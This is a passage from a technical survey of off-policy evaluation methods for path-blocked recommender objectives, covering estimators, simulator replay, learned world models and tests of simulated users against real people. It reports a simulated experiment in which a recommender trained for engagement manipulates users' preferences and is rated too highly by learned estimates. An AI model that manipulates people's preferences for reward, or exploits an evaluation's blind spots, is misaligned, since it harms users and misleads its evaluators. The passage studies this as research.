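| Regression-based | Simple | -0.030 | -0.031 | 95.7% | 88.3% |
| Regression-based | Super Learner | -0.006 | -0.001 | 92.3% | 94.3% |

Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value. With the simple models, coverage got worse as the data grew, because the intervals narrowed around a value that was slightly wrong. At 500 people, the intervals were wide enough to usually contain the true value despite the bias. Super Learner's intervals were somewhat too narrow in small samples and nearly the right width at 8,000 people.

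A third experiment tested every combination of correct and incorrect models that should be harmless in theory. There were three such combinations for the density-based estimator and six for the regression-based one. The estimates stayed centred on the true value in all nine cases, but were clearly biased when every model was wrong.

These tests were fairly easy for the present purpose. The treatments' direct effects on the intermediate variables averaged less than half a standard deviation, so the two groups overlapped a great deal. By comparison, if being hooked meant passing a threshold on a bell-shaped mood scale, bait in the running example would shift moods by about 1.4 standard deviations relative to balanced content. The tests also involved only two treatments, far fewer than the decisions a recommender makes each day. Ou and colleagues note that longer sequences require regressions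 for many action histories, some of which are rare in the data.

On real data, the choice of models can matter more than robustness theory might suggest. Ou and colleagues applied the regression-based estimator to 2,850 participants in the Framingham Heart Study to estimate how much sustained smoking affects blood pressure through body weight. The estimated reduction along that path was 1.82 mm Hg with simple regressions (95% interval 0.47 to 3.18) and 0.65 mm Hg with Super Learner (0.12 to 1.19). Both intervals exclude zero, but the first estimate is almost three times the second, and the true value is unknown.

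### Learning a policy with weighted Q-learning

The estimators so far evaluate a policy already chosen, whereas Q-learning finds one. A Q-function gives the expected final reward of an action, given the history so far and assuming the best choices afterwards. The analyst starts at the last step, regresses the reward on history and action, and finds each person's highest predicted reward across the possible actions. The analyst then uses that prediction as the outcome in the regression for the step before, and repeats this back to the first step.

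In the path-specific version by Nabi and colleagues, the Q-functions describe an altered world in which the delicate state responds to the default actions. The log comes from the real world, so each regression weights its rows by the state weight for that step. In the one-step running example, calm bait rows get a weight of 2.67, hooked bait rows get 0.286, and balanced rows get 1. The weighted click rates are 0.42 for bait and 0.52 for balanced content, so the learned policy shows balanced content.

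Each regression uses the weight for only one step, whereas importance sampling multiplies the weights for all steps, so the estimates should be much less erratic over long histories. But the method requires both the state models and the Q-functions to be right, and it doesn't correct for errors in either. Nabi and colleagues leave a robust version to future work. For a path-blocked objective, the analyst also has to take the numerators of the state weights from the previous section's multi-step formula, and the regressions have to include the delicate states seen so far.

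### Long-run averages

For processes that go on indefinitely, Ge and colleagues combine the long-run ratios from the previous section with a model of future rewards. Let $\eta$ be a policy's average reward per step. Their value function $Q(s,a)$ is the total amount by which rewards are expected to exceed $\eta$ from now on, after starting in state *s* with action *a*. For an ordinary policy, the estimator averages

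$$\hat\eta+\hat\omega(s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\mu(a\mid s)}\Big[r+\hat Q(s',\pi)-\hat Q(s,a)-\hat\eta\Big]$$

over all logged steps, where $\hat Q(s',\pi)$ is the value of the next state under the policy. The bracket compares the model's forecast before the step with its forecast after seeing one more reward and the next state. If the value model is right, the difference averages zero. If the ratios and logging probabilities are right instead, the weighted term removes the value model's error.

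Their mixed processes need more elaborate corrections. When the mixing affects only the current step, the estimator is triply robust, and a correct reward model can make up for a wrong model of the mediator (the variable on the path of interest). A path-blocked value is closer to the process in which the mixing happens at every step, where the estimator is only doubly robust. Both sets of models that would make that estimator correct include the mediator model, because the long-run ratio and the value function are both defined with mediators drawn from it. So in path-blocking, no other model can make up for a wrong model of how actions affect people, even if the platform knows its logging probabilities exactly. In the one-step estimator, those probabilities and a good reward model would be enough.

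In the simulations modelled on the interns' data, estimates of the delayed effects from fitted models alone also stayed biased, whereas the combined estimator's error kept falling with more people and more days. Adapting the estimator to path-blocked values, as in the previous section, changes the state weight, so the correction terms would have to be derived again.

### The HIV records

Nabi and colleagues ran four methods on their Nigerian HIV records, holding adherence and drug toxicity at reference levels. The plug-in results are those given earlier. Value search, the only method to use the three-part estimator, tried a series of CD4 count cut-offs for assigning patients to one of two groups of drugs. G-estimation models each treatment's effect relative to a reference treatment. All values are expected log CD4 counts under the best policy each method found, with 95% intervals.

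| Method | Decisions | Path-specific policy | Ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 2 | 6.89 (5.76 to 7.10) | 6.79 (5.68 to 6.90) |
| Q-learning | 2 | 7.34 (6.10 to 7.55) | 6.89 (5.82 to 7.12) |
| Value search | 1 | 5.58 (5.54 to 5.62) | 5.56 (5.55 to 5.58) |
| G-estimation | 1 | 5.62 (5.50 to 5.67) | 5.79 (5.59 to 6.04) |

Under the treatments that patients actually received, the average outcome was 5.64 after a year, which is the comparison for the two-decision methods, and 5.54 after six months, which is the comparison for the others. Three of the methods give the path-specific policy a higher value than the ordinary one, but G-estimation gives it a lower value. To explain the higher values, Nabi and colleagues suggest that the more effective drugs may be harder to take, so a policy does better when adherence stays at the level of an easy drug.

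The two-decision values look too high. Converted from logarithms, they imply that a typical patient would go from about 280 cells per cubic millimetre to 980 by the plug-in estimate and 1,540 by Q-learning. The paper gives the normal range as 500 to 1,500. Both methods choose the treatment with the highest fitted outcome, so they also select overestimates, and neither has a correction term to reduce them. Value search predicts a rise from about 255 to 265, although its task was easier, with one decision and a simple rule.

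Holding adherence and toxicity fixed noticeably changed the cut-off. The best CD4 count for switching between drug groups was 550 for the path-specific policy and 250 for the ordinary one. So blocking a path can change the recommended action even when the estimated values barely differ.

Doctors chose these treatments using their own judgement, and nobody treated patients with the learned policies. The records therefore can't show whether the estimates were right, or what would happen if an AI system trained on them and could exploit their errors.

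### Notifications to medical interns

Ge and colleagues analysed a trial with medical interns that is closer to a recommender. Each day, a phone app sent each intern a notification with probability 0.75. The notifications were meant to help, but they lowered the average mood score by 0.100 (standard error 0.041) compared with sending none.

| Part of the effect on mood | Random notifications | Policy that depends on mood |
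|---|---|---|
| Same day, direct | -0.007 (0.007) | 0.018 (0.006) |
| Same day, through steps and sleep | -0.000 (0.001) | -0.001 (0.001) |
| Delayed, direct | -0.085 (0.034) | 0.077 (0.030) |
| Delayed, through steps and sleep | -0.008 (0.004) | -0.005 (0.005) |
| Total | -0.100 (0.041) | 0.090 (0.037) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. An earlier analysis of the trial had found that notifications lower the mood of people who are already in a good one, and most of the interns were in a good mood. Ge and colleagues therefore also evaluated a policy that sends or withholds a notification depending on the previous day's mood, and it raised the average score by 0.090. They learned that policy from the same trial, so the figure may be somewhat too high.

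The app sent its messages at random and did not learn from the responses. The trial provides good data for estimating delayed effects, but it offers no evidence about a system that looks for ways to change people's moods, or about whether a path-blocked objective would stop such a system from doing so.

In the table, "direct" means that the effect doesn't pass through steps or sleep. It can still pass through mood. Ge and colleagues use the previous day's mood as the state, so every delayed effect passes through it, including the -0.085. A designer who treated steps and sleep as the delicate state would leave that effect in the objective. Treating the previous day's mood as delicate would block it, leaving roughly the same-day effects, which add up to -0.007 and can't be distinguished from zero.

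## Replaying interactions in a structural simulator

With a structural simulator, an analyst can simulate a visitor under two policies with the same random noise and so produce the mixed condition, which no row of the log contains.

### The replay procedure

The log doesn't record the noise, but each logged episode narrows down what it could have been. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use this to replay hospital patients under a new treatment policy. They draw noise that is consistent with a patient's record, then rerun the simulator with that noise and the new policy. A path-blocked value needs one more run, because the delicate trajectory has to come from the default policy:

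```
for each logged episode:
    repeat K times:
        u = noise drawn from P(noise | episode)
        z = delicate trajectory from running the default policy with noise u
        G = total reward from running the candidate policy with noise u,
            with z in place of the delicate state at every step
        save G
return the average of the saved values
```

In the running example, each visitor has two noise values, $u_Z$ and $u_R$, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Visitors become hooked if $u_Z$ is below the content's hooking rate, which is 0.2 for balanced content and 0.7 for bait. They click if $u_R$ is below the click rate for their content and state.

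A visitor who saw bait, became hooked and clicked must have $u_Z$ below 0.7 and $u_R$ below 0.9. In the default run, balanced content hooks them only if $u_Z$ is below 0.2, which has a probability of 2/7. In the candidate run, they see bait with their state from the default run imposed. If that state is "hooked", they click for certain. If it is "calm", they click only if $u_R$ is below 0.3, which has a probability of 1/3. Their replayed click rate is 2/7 + 5/7 × 1/3 = 0.52.

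Suppose we change one function so that balanced content hooks the visitors whose $u_Z$ is above 0.8. It still hooks 20% of visitors, but they are now visitors who stay calm when shown bait.

| Visitor who saw bait | Share of bait rows | Replayed click rate, first simulator | Replayed click rate, second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked, clicked | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Hooked, didn't click | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
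| Calm, clicked | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| Calm, didn't click | 0.21 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Average | | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Both simulators reproduce the log exactly and give the correct path-blocked value of 0.42, but their predictions for individuals differ. For a calm visitor who ignored bait, the chance that they would have clicked on it in their baseline state is zero in the first simulator and 57% in the second.

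### When the average depends on the functions

The choice of functions never affects the average used to estimate a policy's ordinary value. Oberst and Sontag prove that averaging replays over all logged episodes gives the policy's expected reward, because across episodes the inferred noise has the same distribution as fresh noise. An analyst who wants only the average can draw fresh noise instead of inferring it.

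A path-blocked average is more sensitive to how the simulator models noise, because it combines two simulated runs of the same person. In the notifications example, the replay gives 4.8 clicks if both kinds of content gain subscribers among people with low values of the same noise variable, and 3.6 if balanced content instead gains them among people with high values.

Interventional draws avoid this because the two runs start from the same recorded state but use separate noise. The simulator then needs only the right probabilities for states and rewards, and it gives 4.32 clicks whichever functions produce them. A claim about what this visitor would have done also requires the right functions.

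### Two orderings of the same probabilities

Oberst and Sontag use an example with four possible next states to show how little the data constrain the functions. Suppose that in the log, action *a* led to state 2, and the analyst wants to know where action *a′* would have led.

| Next state | Probability after *a* | Probability after *a′* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
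| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

One way to simulate this is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are the states' probabilities, draw a random point, and return the state whose segment contains it. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the point for the logged outcome lay between 0.25 and 0.5. After *a′*, state 2 covers 0 to 0.25 and state 3 covers 0.25 to 0.5, so the replay always gives state 3.

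With the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the logged outcome again places the point between 0.25 and 0.5. But after *a′*, state 4 now occupies the line from 0.25 to 0.75, so the replay always gives state 4. The two orderings have the same probabilities after every action, so no log or experiment can distinguish them.

### The Gumbel-max model

The first ordering gives an odd answer. Switching to *a′* makes state 3 less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before, yet the person moves from 2 to 3. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that rules this out. If state *i* occurred, the replay may move to state *j* only if the change of action multiplies the probability of *j* by more than it multiplies the probability of *i*:

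$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j}>\frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

In the example, these ratios are 0 for state 1, 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4. Someone who reached state 2 may therefore stay there or move to state 4.

Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition for any set of probabilities. Each possible state gets a score, the logarithm of its probability plus a random number $g_j$ from the Gumbel distribution, and the state with the highest score occurs:

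$$S'=\arg\max_j\,\{\log P(S'=j\mid s,a)+g_j\}$$

A replay keeps the random numbers and changes the probabilities. A losing state can overtake the winner only if its log-probability rises by more than the winner's, which is the stability condition. To infer the random numbers behind a logged outcome, the analyst can draw many sets and keep those that reproduce it. A faster method draws the winning score first, then draws the other scores from values below it.

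In the four-state example, the Gumbel-max model leaves the person in state 2 with probability 0.77 and moves them to state 4 with probability 0.23. The second ordering also satisfies stability for these two actions but moves the person to state 4 every time, so stability narrows the possibilities but still allows more than one.

This assumption can also fail for people. Oberst and Sontag prove that with only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, which means that an action that makes an outcome more likely overall never prevents it for anyone. In the notifications example, everyone who would subscribe after balanced content would then also subscribe after bait. A Gumbel-max simulator would give 4.8 clicks even if the two kinds of content appealed to entirely different people and the true value was 3.6. Different content often appeals to different people, so recommender designers have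 little reason to assume monotonicity.

### The sepsis simulation

Oberst and Sontag tested their method on simulated sepsis patients, for whom they could check the estimates against the truth. Each patient has four vital signs, and doctors can give antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, or mechanical ventilation. A patient leaves hospital, for a reward of 1, once all four signs are normal and treatment has stopped. A patient with three or more abnormal signs dies, for a reward of -1. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose levels fluctuate more.

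The logging policy was the best policy for the simulator, except that it took a random alternative action 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 patients for up to 20 steps each, then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting and computed the best policy under those estimates. This new policy should have been worse than the logging policy, since it came from limited and incomplete data.

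They repeated the experiment 100 times, and then again without hiding any variables. The table shows average rewards.

| Quantity | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Everything recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy, true | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| New policy, true | -0.27 | -0.19 |
| New policy, self-normalised weights, same data | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| New policy, self-normalised weights, fresh data | 0.32 | -0.04 |
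| New policy, simulated in the fitted model | 0.81 | 0.58 |

With the variables hidden, the fitted model overestimated the new policy's value by more than 1 on a scale from -1 to 1. Its estimates ranged only from 0.57 to 0.96, while the true values ranged from -0.59 to 0.05. The weighted estimates on the same data at least varied enough to raise suspicion, with 95% of them between -0.42 and 0.99. Recording all the variables reduced the fitted model's error but didn't remove it. The full model had 1,440 states instead of 144, and 1,000 patients are few for estimating that many transitions.

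Oberst and Sontag replayed each real patient five times and compared the most common result with what had happened. The average across replays was still about as optimistic as the fitted model's, but the comparison helped to find the mistake. About 10% of patients had died in the record but lived in the replay, and a doctor could check those cases against the full chart.

They examined one of these patients in detail. The replay matched the record until the second time step, when the new policy chose a different treatment. The policy later stopped treatment at times when the patient's glucose was dangerously low, yet all five replays ended in a quick discharge. The fitted model predicted this because it had no glucose variable, and patients in its data whose other three signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped.

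Someone evaluating a recommender could look for similar cases, such as visitors who left the platform in the log but keep clicking in the replay. The check requires information that the simulator lacks, such as the glucose readings here.

### Bounds over every compatible model

An analyst can compute the range of answers that all compatible sets of functions allow, instead of choosing one set. The obvious method lists every rule that assigns a next state to each combination of state and action, then searches over the probabilities of those rules. Ten states and two actions already give 10²⁰ rules. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) proves that the search reduces to short formulas when no hidden variable affects both actions and outcomes.

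Without further assumptions, the range is often too wide to be useful. In the four-state example, the probability that *a′* would have led to state 2 could be anything from 0 to 1, and the same is true for states 3 and 4. Lally and colleagues therefore assume stability and add a condition called counterfactual monotonicity. It requires the observed outcome to be at least as likely in the replay as it would normally be after the other action, and any outcome that could have occurred but didn't to be no more likely than normal. Their formulas then give state 2 a probability between 0.5 and 1, and state 4 a probability between 0 and 0.5.

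The Gumbel-max model's answer of 0.77 lies inside the first range, but the model can violate the added condition. In one of the paper's examples, a state that was possible but didn't occur ordinarily has a probability of 0.6 after the other action, and the Gumbel-max model raises it to 0.65.

The unknown functions matter more when the environment is more random. With both assumptions, the ranges in a navigation task averaged 0.08 wide when moves usually succeeded and 0.55 when moves often went wrong. Lally and colleagues also scored policies in their worst cases. Policies chosen with a Gumbel-max model did worse than policies chosen for the least favourable compatible model, averaging -85 compared with 1,660 in a sepsis task, for example.

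Those ranges treat the transition probabilities as known. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) widen the ranges to allow for probabilities estimated from data. In the navigation task with reliable moves, they replayed 100 paths under a better policy whose true value was 333.

| Simulated paths used to estimate the model | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Width |
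|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

More logged data removes the statistical part of the uncertainty, but a width of 138 remains only because the functions are unknown.

Neither paper bounds a path-blocked value, which would involve the logged, default and candidate runs together. In a case as small as the notifications example, the range is easy to find by hand. If the noise terms are independent, the overlap between the two groups of subscribers can be anywhere from none to all 40 of the subscribers that balanced content recruits, so the value lies between 3.6 and 4.8. The draw's value of 4.32 is within that range and corresponds to an overlap of 24, the number expected by chance.

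### Scoring what the log lacks

A simulator avoids the enormous weights of importance sampling. For the ten independent visits, it requires only the hooking rates and click rates, which can be estimated from the thousands of visits in a log of 1,000 histories. It can also add little computation. In Farquhar and colleagues' recommender experiment, computing the path-blocked objective increased training time by less than 15%.

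Small errors in its transition probabilities can still add up over many visits, as they do in a drift rule for the baseline.

The simulator will also score combinations that never occurred. If bait hooked everyone who saw it, the log would contain no calm visitors who saw bait, and the ranking would depend on the click rate that the simulator's functions implied for them. Running more simulated visitors would only make the result look more precise.

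### Learned world models

Analysts can't estimate a table of transition probabilities by counting for agents built on language models, because the actions and observations are free text. They can instead train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the environment returns after each action. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that learns one from logs. The agent under evaluation acts, the world model generates the next observation as a numerical vector, a converter turns the vector into a form the agent can read, and the agent acts again. Another component predicts the rewards.

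The paper tests this on question answering, science tasks, household tasks and online shopping. The candidate and logging policies differed so much that the likelihood ratios of whole episodes spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Across six comparisons, the rank correlation between estimated and true values averaged 0.82 for the world model, 0.48 for self-normalised importance sampling, -0.15 for a doubly robust estimator and -0.61 for plain importance sampling.

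Five of the six comparisons ranked five versions of one agent, which differed in how often they took random actions, from 0% to 100% of the time. That is easier than ranking five different agents of similar quality. One correlation had a 95% interval from -0.91 to 1. The correlations also don't show whether the estimated values were accurate, which matters when a path-blocked value has to be compared with a threshold or a cost.

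Path-blocking would require changing how the world model generates observations. The model favours observations that lead to futures in which the evaluated agent's actions are likely. Removing this guidance lowered the rank correlation on the shopping task from 0.90 to 0.30. But the simulated person's baseline state must not depend on the candidate policy, and it would if that policy also guided the default run.

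World models can also fail to predict that a different action would have had a different result. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot action sequences, ran them, and kept 484 that failed. A released world model gave 79% of these failures a high predicted value. Xu and colleagues point out that if the training data contain only one action per context, a model can fit them without learning how the alternatives differ. Most interaction logs have this form. After training on altered sequences with verified outcomes, one model overvalued only 30% of the failures. However, it also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of the successful sequences, compared with 31% for a model that had the same amount of extra training on ordinary data.

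Such errors can change how policies compare. In the robot tests of *GroundedDream* (2026), two world models overestimated success most for the weakest policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. A simulator may also get the success rates right but the causes wrong. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that world models whose success rates tracked the real ones could still misrepresent which failures occurred, or when.

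That kind of error is serious for a path-blocked value. Suppose a simulator of the running example has bait hooking 50% of visitors instead of 70%, and calm visitors clicking on it 54% of the time instead of 30%. Bait's ordinary value is 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.72, the same as in the log. But its path-blocked value is 0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.61 instead of 0.42, so an analyst relying on the simulator would choose bait. The analyst therefore has to check the simulated states as well as the simulated clicks.

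Language models can also simulate the environment, including the user, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found simulated users more cooperative than real people, a problem the next section discusses. Even in software environments with exact rules, language models have trouble tracking hidden state. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning turned off, the current state, an action and the code that carries it out. The models predicted the next state correctly at least 99% of the time when the action changed nothing, but 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something.

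The test is strict because one wrong field counts as a failure and some fields, such as clock times, are impossible to predict. But the visible response was often right when the state was wrong. For four of the models, 50% to 64% of the wrong state predictions for actions that changed at least three things still came with exactly the right feedback message.

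## Testing simulated users against real people

A simulator can produce a realistic baseline state only if it correctly represents how people change. Most platforms record only what they showed and what people chose, so an analyst must infer preferences from choices and learn how those preferences change. The analyst also needs evidence that real people change the way simulated users do.

### Learning preference change from choices

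In their 2022 paper on natural preference shifts (the changes people would undergo with a random recommender), Carroll and colleagues show how to learn such a model from logs. The logs record slates (the lists of items the recommender offered) and the item each user picked from each slate. A vector *x* describes an item, and a vector *u* the user's current preferences. Engagement is the product $u^\top x$, which is large when the item suits those preferences.

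To link choices to preferences, they assume a choice model, a fixed rule for how likely someone with given preferences is to pick each item:

$$P(x\mid s,u)\;\propto\;P(s=x)\,e^{\beta\,x^\top u}$$

Here $P(s=x)$ is the share of the slate $s$ that consists of items like $x$, and $\beta$ sets how closely people follow their preferences. People pick at random from the slate when $\beta$ is zero and nearly always take the best match when it is large.

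A neural network takes a user's past slates and choices as input and outputs a probability distribution over that user's preferences at the next step. The choice model uses this distribution and the next slate to compute a probability for each item. Training adjusts the network to give high probabilities to the items people picked. The network is never given anyone's actual preferences, so it learns whatever preferences would explain the choices.

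The analyst can then use the trained network to simulate a policy that has never run. The new policy selects a slate, and the analyst draws a choice from the network's predicted probabilities. The analyst adds both to the user's history as if they had happened, and repeats the process for as many steps as needed. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of the user's preferences under the new policy.

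A policy baseline may also require removing the effects of past influence. To do this, Carroll and colleagues use one network to infer a user's initial preferences from later behaviour, and another to predict how those preferences would have developed under a different policy. This loses some information, because initial preferences only partly determine later ones. In their experiment, these counterfactual estimates were somewhat less accurate than the forecasts.

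The assumed choice model is the method's main weakness. Someone who picks sport a little more often than politics may have a mild taste for sport and choose carefully, or a strong taste and choose carelessly, and the choices alone don't show which. Carroll and colleagues argue that some such assumption is almost unavoidable, because otherwise the analyst must learn what the preferences are, how they change and how they affect choices all at once. Even with a known choice model, different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply the same choices, though Carroll and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in their experiment.

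### A manipulative recommender that scored too well

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences they could look up. Preferences and items are directions on a circle. Users start at around 130 degrees, and they choose more predictably when their preferences are near 80 degrees, and still more predictably near 270. Predictable users engage more, so a recommender that plans ahead gains by moving people to 270 degrees. Users drift towards 80 degrees instead under random recommendations.

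The dataset had 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, with 7,500 for training and 2,500 for validation. In half of the trajectories, the recommender picked at random among slates that each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of content 80% of the time and a concentrated slate the other 20%.

On the validation data, the network predicted preferences and choices about as well as a calculation that used the true rules for how preferences change. It also performed well with a moderately wrong choice model. With a worse choice model, it predicted choices less accurately, and an analyst could notice this drop in accuracy with real users too. The network also closely reproduced how preferences develop under purely random recommendations, a policy similar to those in the training data but not among them.

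Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders with reinforcement learning. The unpenalised one maximised engagement over all ten steps. The penalised one also had to choose content that suited both the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations. The table shows total engagement over the ten steps, with the items users picked scored under different preferences. The true values come from the simulation's actual rules, and the estimates come from the learned network.

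| Preferences that judge the items | Unpenalised, true | Unpenalised, estimated | Penalised, true | Penalised, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own at the time | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Initial | -0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Natural shifts | -1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

The estimates rank the two recommenders correctly on the sum, but they make the manipulative one look much better than it is. Judged by natural shifts, its true score is negative, meaning that the items people picked were on balance a bad match for who they would otherwise have become. Its estimated score is well above zero, so anyone who required only a positive score would have approved it. The estimates also shrink the penalised recommender's lead on this measure from 5.66 to 1.83.

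The network probably underestimated how far this recommender moved people. Its estimates of the three scores are closer together than the true scores, as they would be if people had hardly moved and their current, initial and natural preferences were similar. This may be because the training data contain almost nobody whom a recommender pushed the same way for ten steps. If the recommender drew a new concentrated slate at every step, the chance that all ten fell within 30 degrees of a given direction was about 8 in 100 million.

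The natural-shifts score is the closest thing in this experiment to a path-blocked value. It uses the baseline preferences to rate the items, but the user whom the recommender has influenced still picks them. In a path-blocked value, the baseline user would also pick the items.

The users behind the "true" columns were also simulated, with rules adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. Carroll and colleagues set up the environment so that manipulation would be rewarded. Users had to pick something from every slate, so nobody could lose interest and leave. In the results above, the network used the same choice model that generated the data. Real users' preferences may be harder to infer. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that GPT-4o, playing a participant, showed more extreme and more consistent writing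 styles than people did, which made its preferences easier to infer.

### Why predicting the next choice is not enough

Carroll and colleagues suggest that a model's success in predicting behaviour can give confidence in its estimates of preference shifts, but another result in their paper shows that this confidence should be limited. They trained a second unpenalised recommender entirely inside the learned model, which estimated the recommender's ordinary engagement at 6.49, close to the true 6.40. Judged by natural shifts, the model's estimate was 1.48, while the true value was -1.83.

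A model can predict every choice correctly and still be wrong about how content changes people. In the running example, suppose the platform has only ever shown bait and a visitor's state stays the same after the first visit. In one model, bait hooks 70% of visitors at that first visit. In the other, 70% were already hooked when they arrived, and content changes nobody.

| | Bait hooks people | People arrive hooked |
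|---|---|---|
| Hooked after bait | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Click rate on bait | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Hooked after balanced content | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Path-blocked value of bait | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Path-blocked value of balanced content | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Both models give the same probability to every possible sequence of clicks in the log, so they do equally well on any held-out choices, but one ranks balanced content first and the other ranks bait first.

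Logs of balanced content would help tell the two models apart, but only if the choice model is right. Visitors would click on balanced content 52% of the time under the first model and 57% under the second. If the data showed 52%, the second model could still fit if hooked people clicked on balanced content about 53% of the time instead of 60%.

Slow change is also easy to miss. Suppose 1% of calm visitors become hooked at each visit, whatever they see. If a model includes everyone's correct current state but no changes between states, its predicted probability that a calm visitor's next click is on bait will be off by only 0.6 percentage points. After 51 visits, though, 40% of people who started calm are hooked, enough for bait to overtake balanced content.

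Predicting a person's next choice in a test is also easier than simulating them. The model gets the person's real history before each prediction, so its earlier mistakes don't affect later predictions, whereas mistakes in a simulation can build up.

### Language models in the role of the user

Developers of AI agents increasingly use a language model to play the user. In 2026, several research groups compared such simulators with people. Three of these studies use versions of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests such as changing a flight or returning an order, while a language model plays the customer.

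*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. It scored simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely their behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent matched those of people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and rarely complained. As a simulator, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people.

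A prompt based on the study's findings made one simulator more humanlike in some respects but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators either, so newer models won't necessarily imitate people more closely. Because the participants acted out a customer's instructions in a single conversation, the study measured how people talk to an agent but not how weeks of using one might change them.

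The same agent can appear better or worse depending on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks. It succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. They also recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. For US participants, the agent's success rate with people differed from its rate with simulated users by an average of 15.1 percentage points across difficulty levels.

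These errors went in both directions. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks where it always failed with simulated users, but only 39.0% of the time with people on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulator can therefore be much less accurate for some users than for others, which would distort any policy that treats those groups differently.

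*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) found an even larger effect of the simulating model. With GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks, the average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulators. In 24.4% of the agent's successes, the simulated user broke its instructions, most often by revealing information before the agent asked for it. This hardly affected the success rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations.

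Both studies again use single conversations, and neither measures preference change. Jain and Sandhu also check simulators against their instructions rather than against people. Still, the two studies give an idea of how much the choice of simulator can matter, since the spreads of 9 and 15 points are about as large as the 10-point gap between balanced content and bait in the running example.

### Customers who lose interest

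Participants who receive a goal from researchers have no reason to change their minds about it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead studies people with their own goals, using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customer went on to pay in 793 of them.

Chen stopped the conversations at several points, gave a simulator the real history up to there, and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another language model rated both the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). On average, the simulated messages scored higher than the real ones, by only 0.09 points for customers who eventually paid but by 0.40 points for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of the messages tested, while their simulated versions resisted in 13.5%.

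Telling the simulator it could be bored or impatient reduced its average error by a factor of five. However, the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed, because the simulator also showed this lack of interest when simulating buyers, making them too reluctant.

This is closer to what a path-blocked estimate needs, since willingness to buy is a state that the sales agent is trying to change. The error would also make a pushy policy look better than it is, because 75% of simulated customers considered the offer after a sales pitch, compared with 45% of real ones. But each test covers only one message and starts from a real history, so it doesn't show how the same customer's willingness would have developed with a different agent.

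Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, cover a longer period. They collected three months of logs from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou and asked 11 language models to predict what each user would do next. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100, while human annotators given the same information scored 56.11. The models predicted too much activity and made different users behave too similarly.

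The study measures change over time by comparing each user's topics on one day with those on the next, on a scale where 0 means identical topics and 1 means no overlap. The average was 0.63 for the real users and 0.17 in LoCoMo, a separate dataset of artificial long-term conversations. This suggests that simulated users may change topics less than real ones, but LoCoMo didn't come from the simulators in the test. Topics can also vary from day to day because the platform showed something else, without any lasting change in preferences. Since the simulated users never interact with a recommender, the benchmark can't test how their preferences would respond to a new one.

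### Faults that evaluation suites miss

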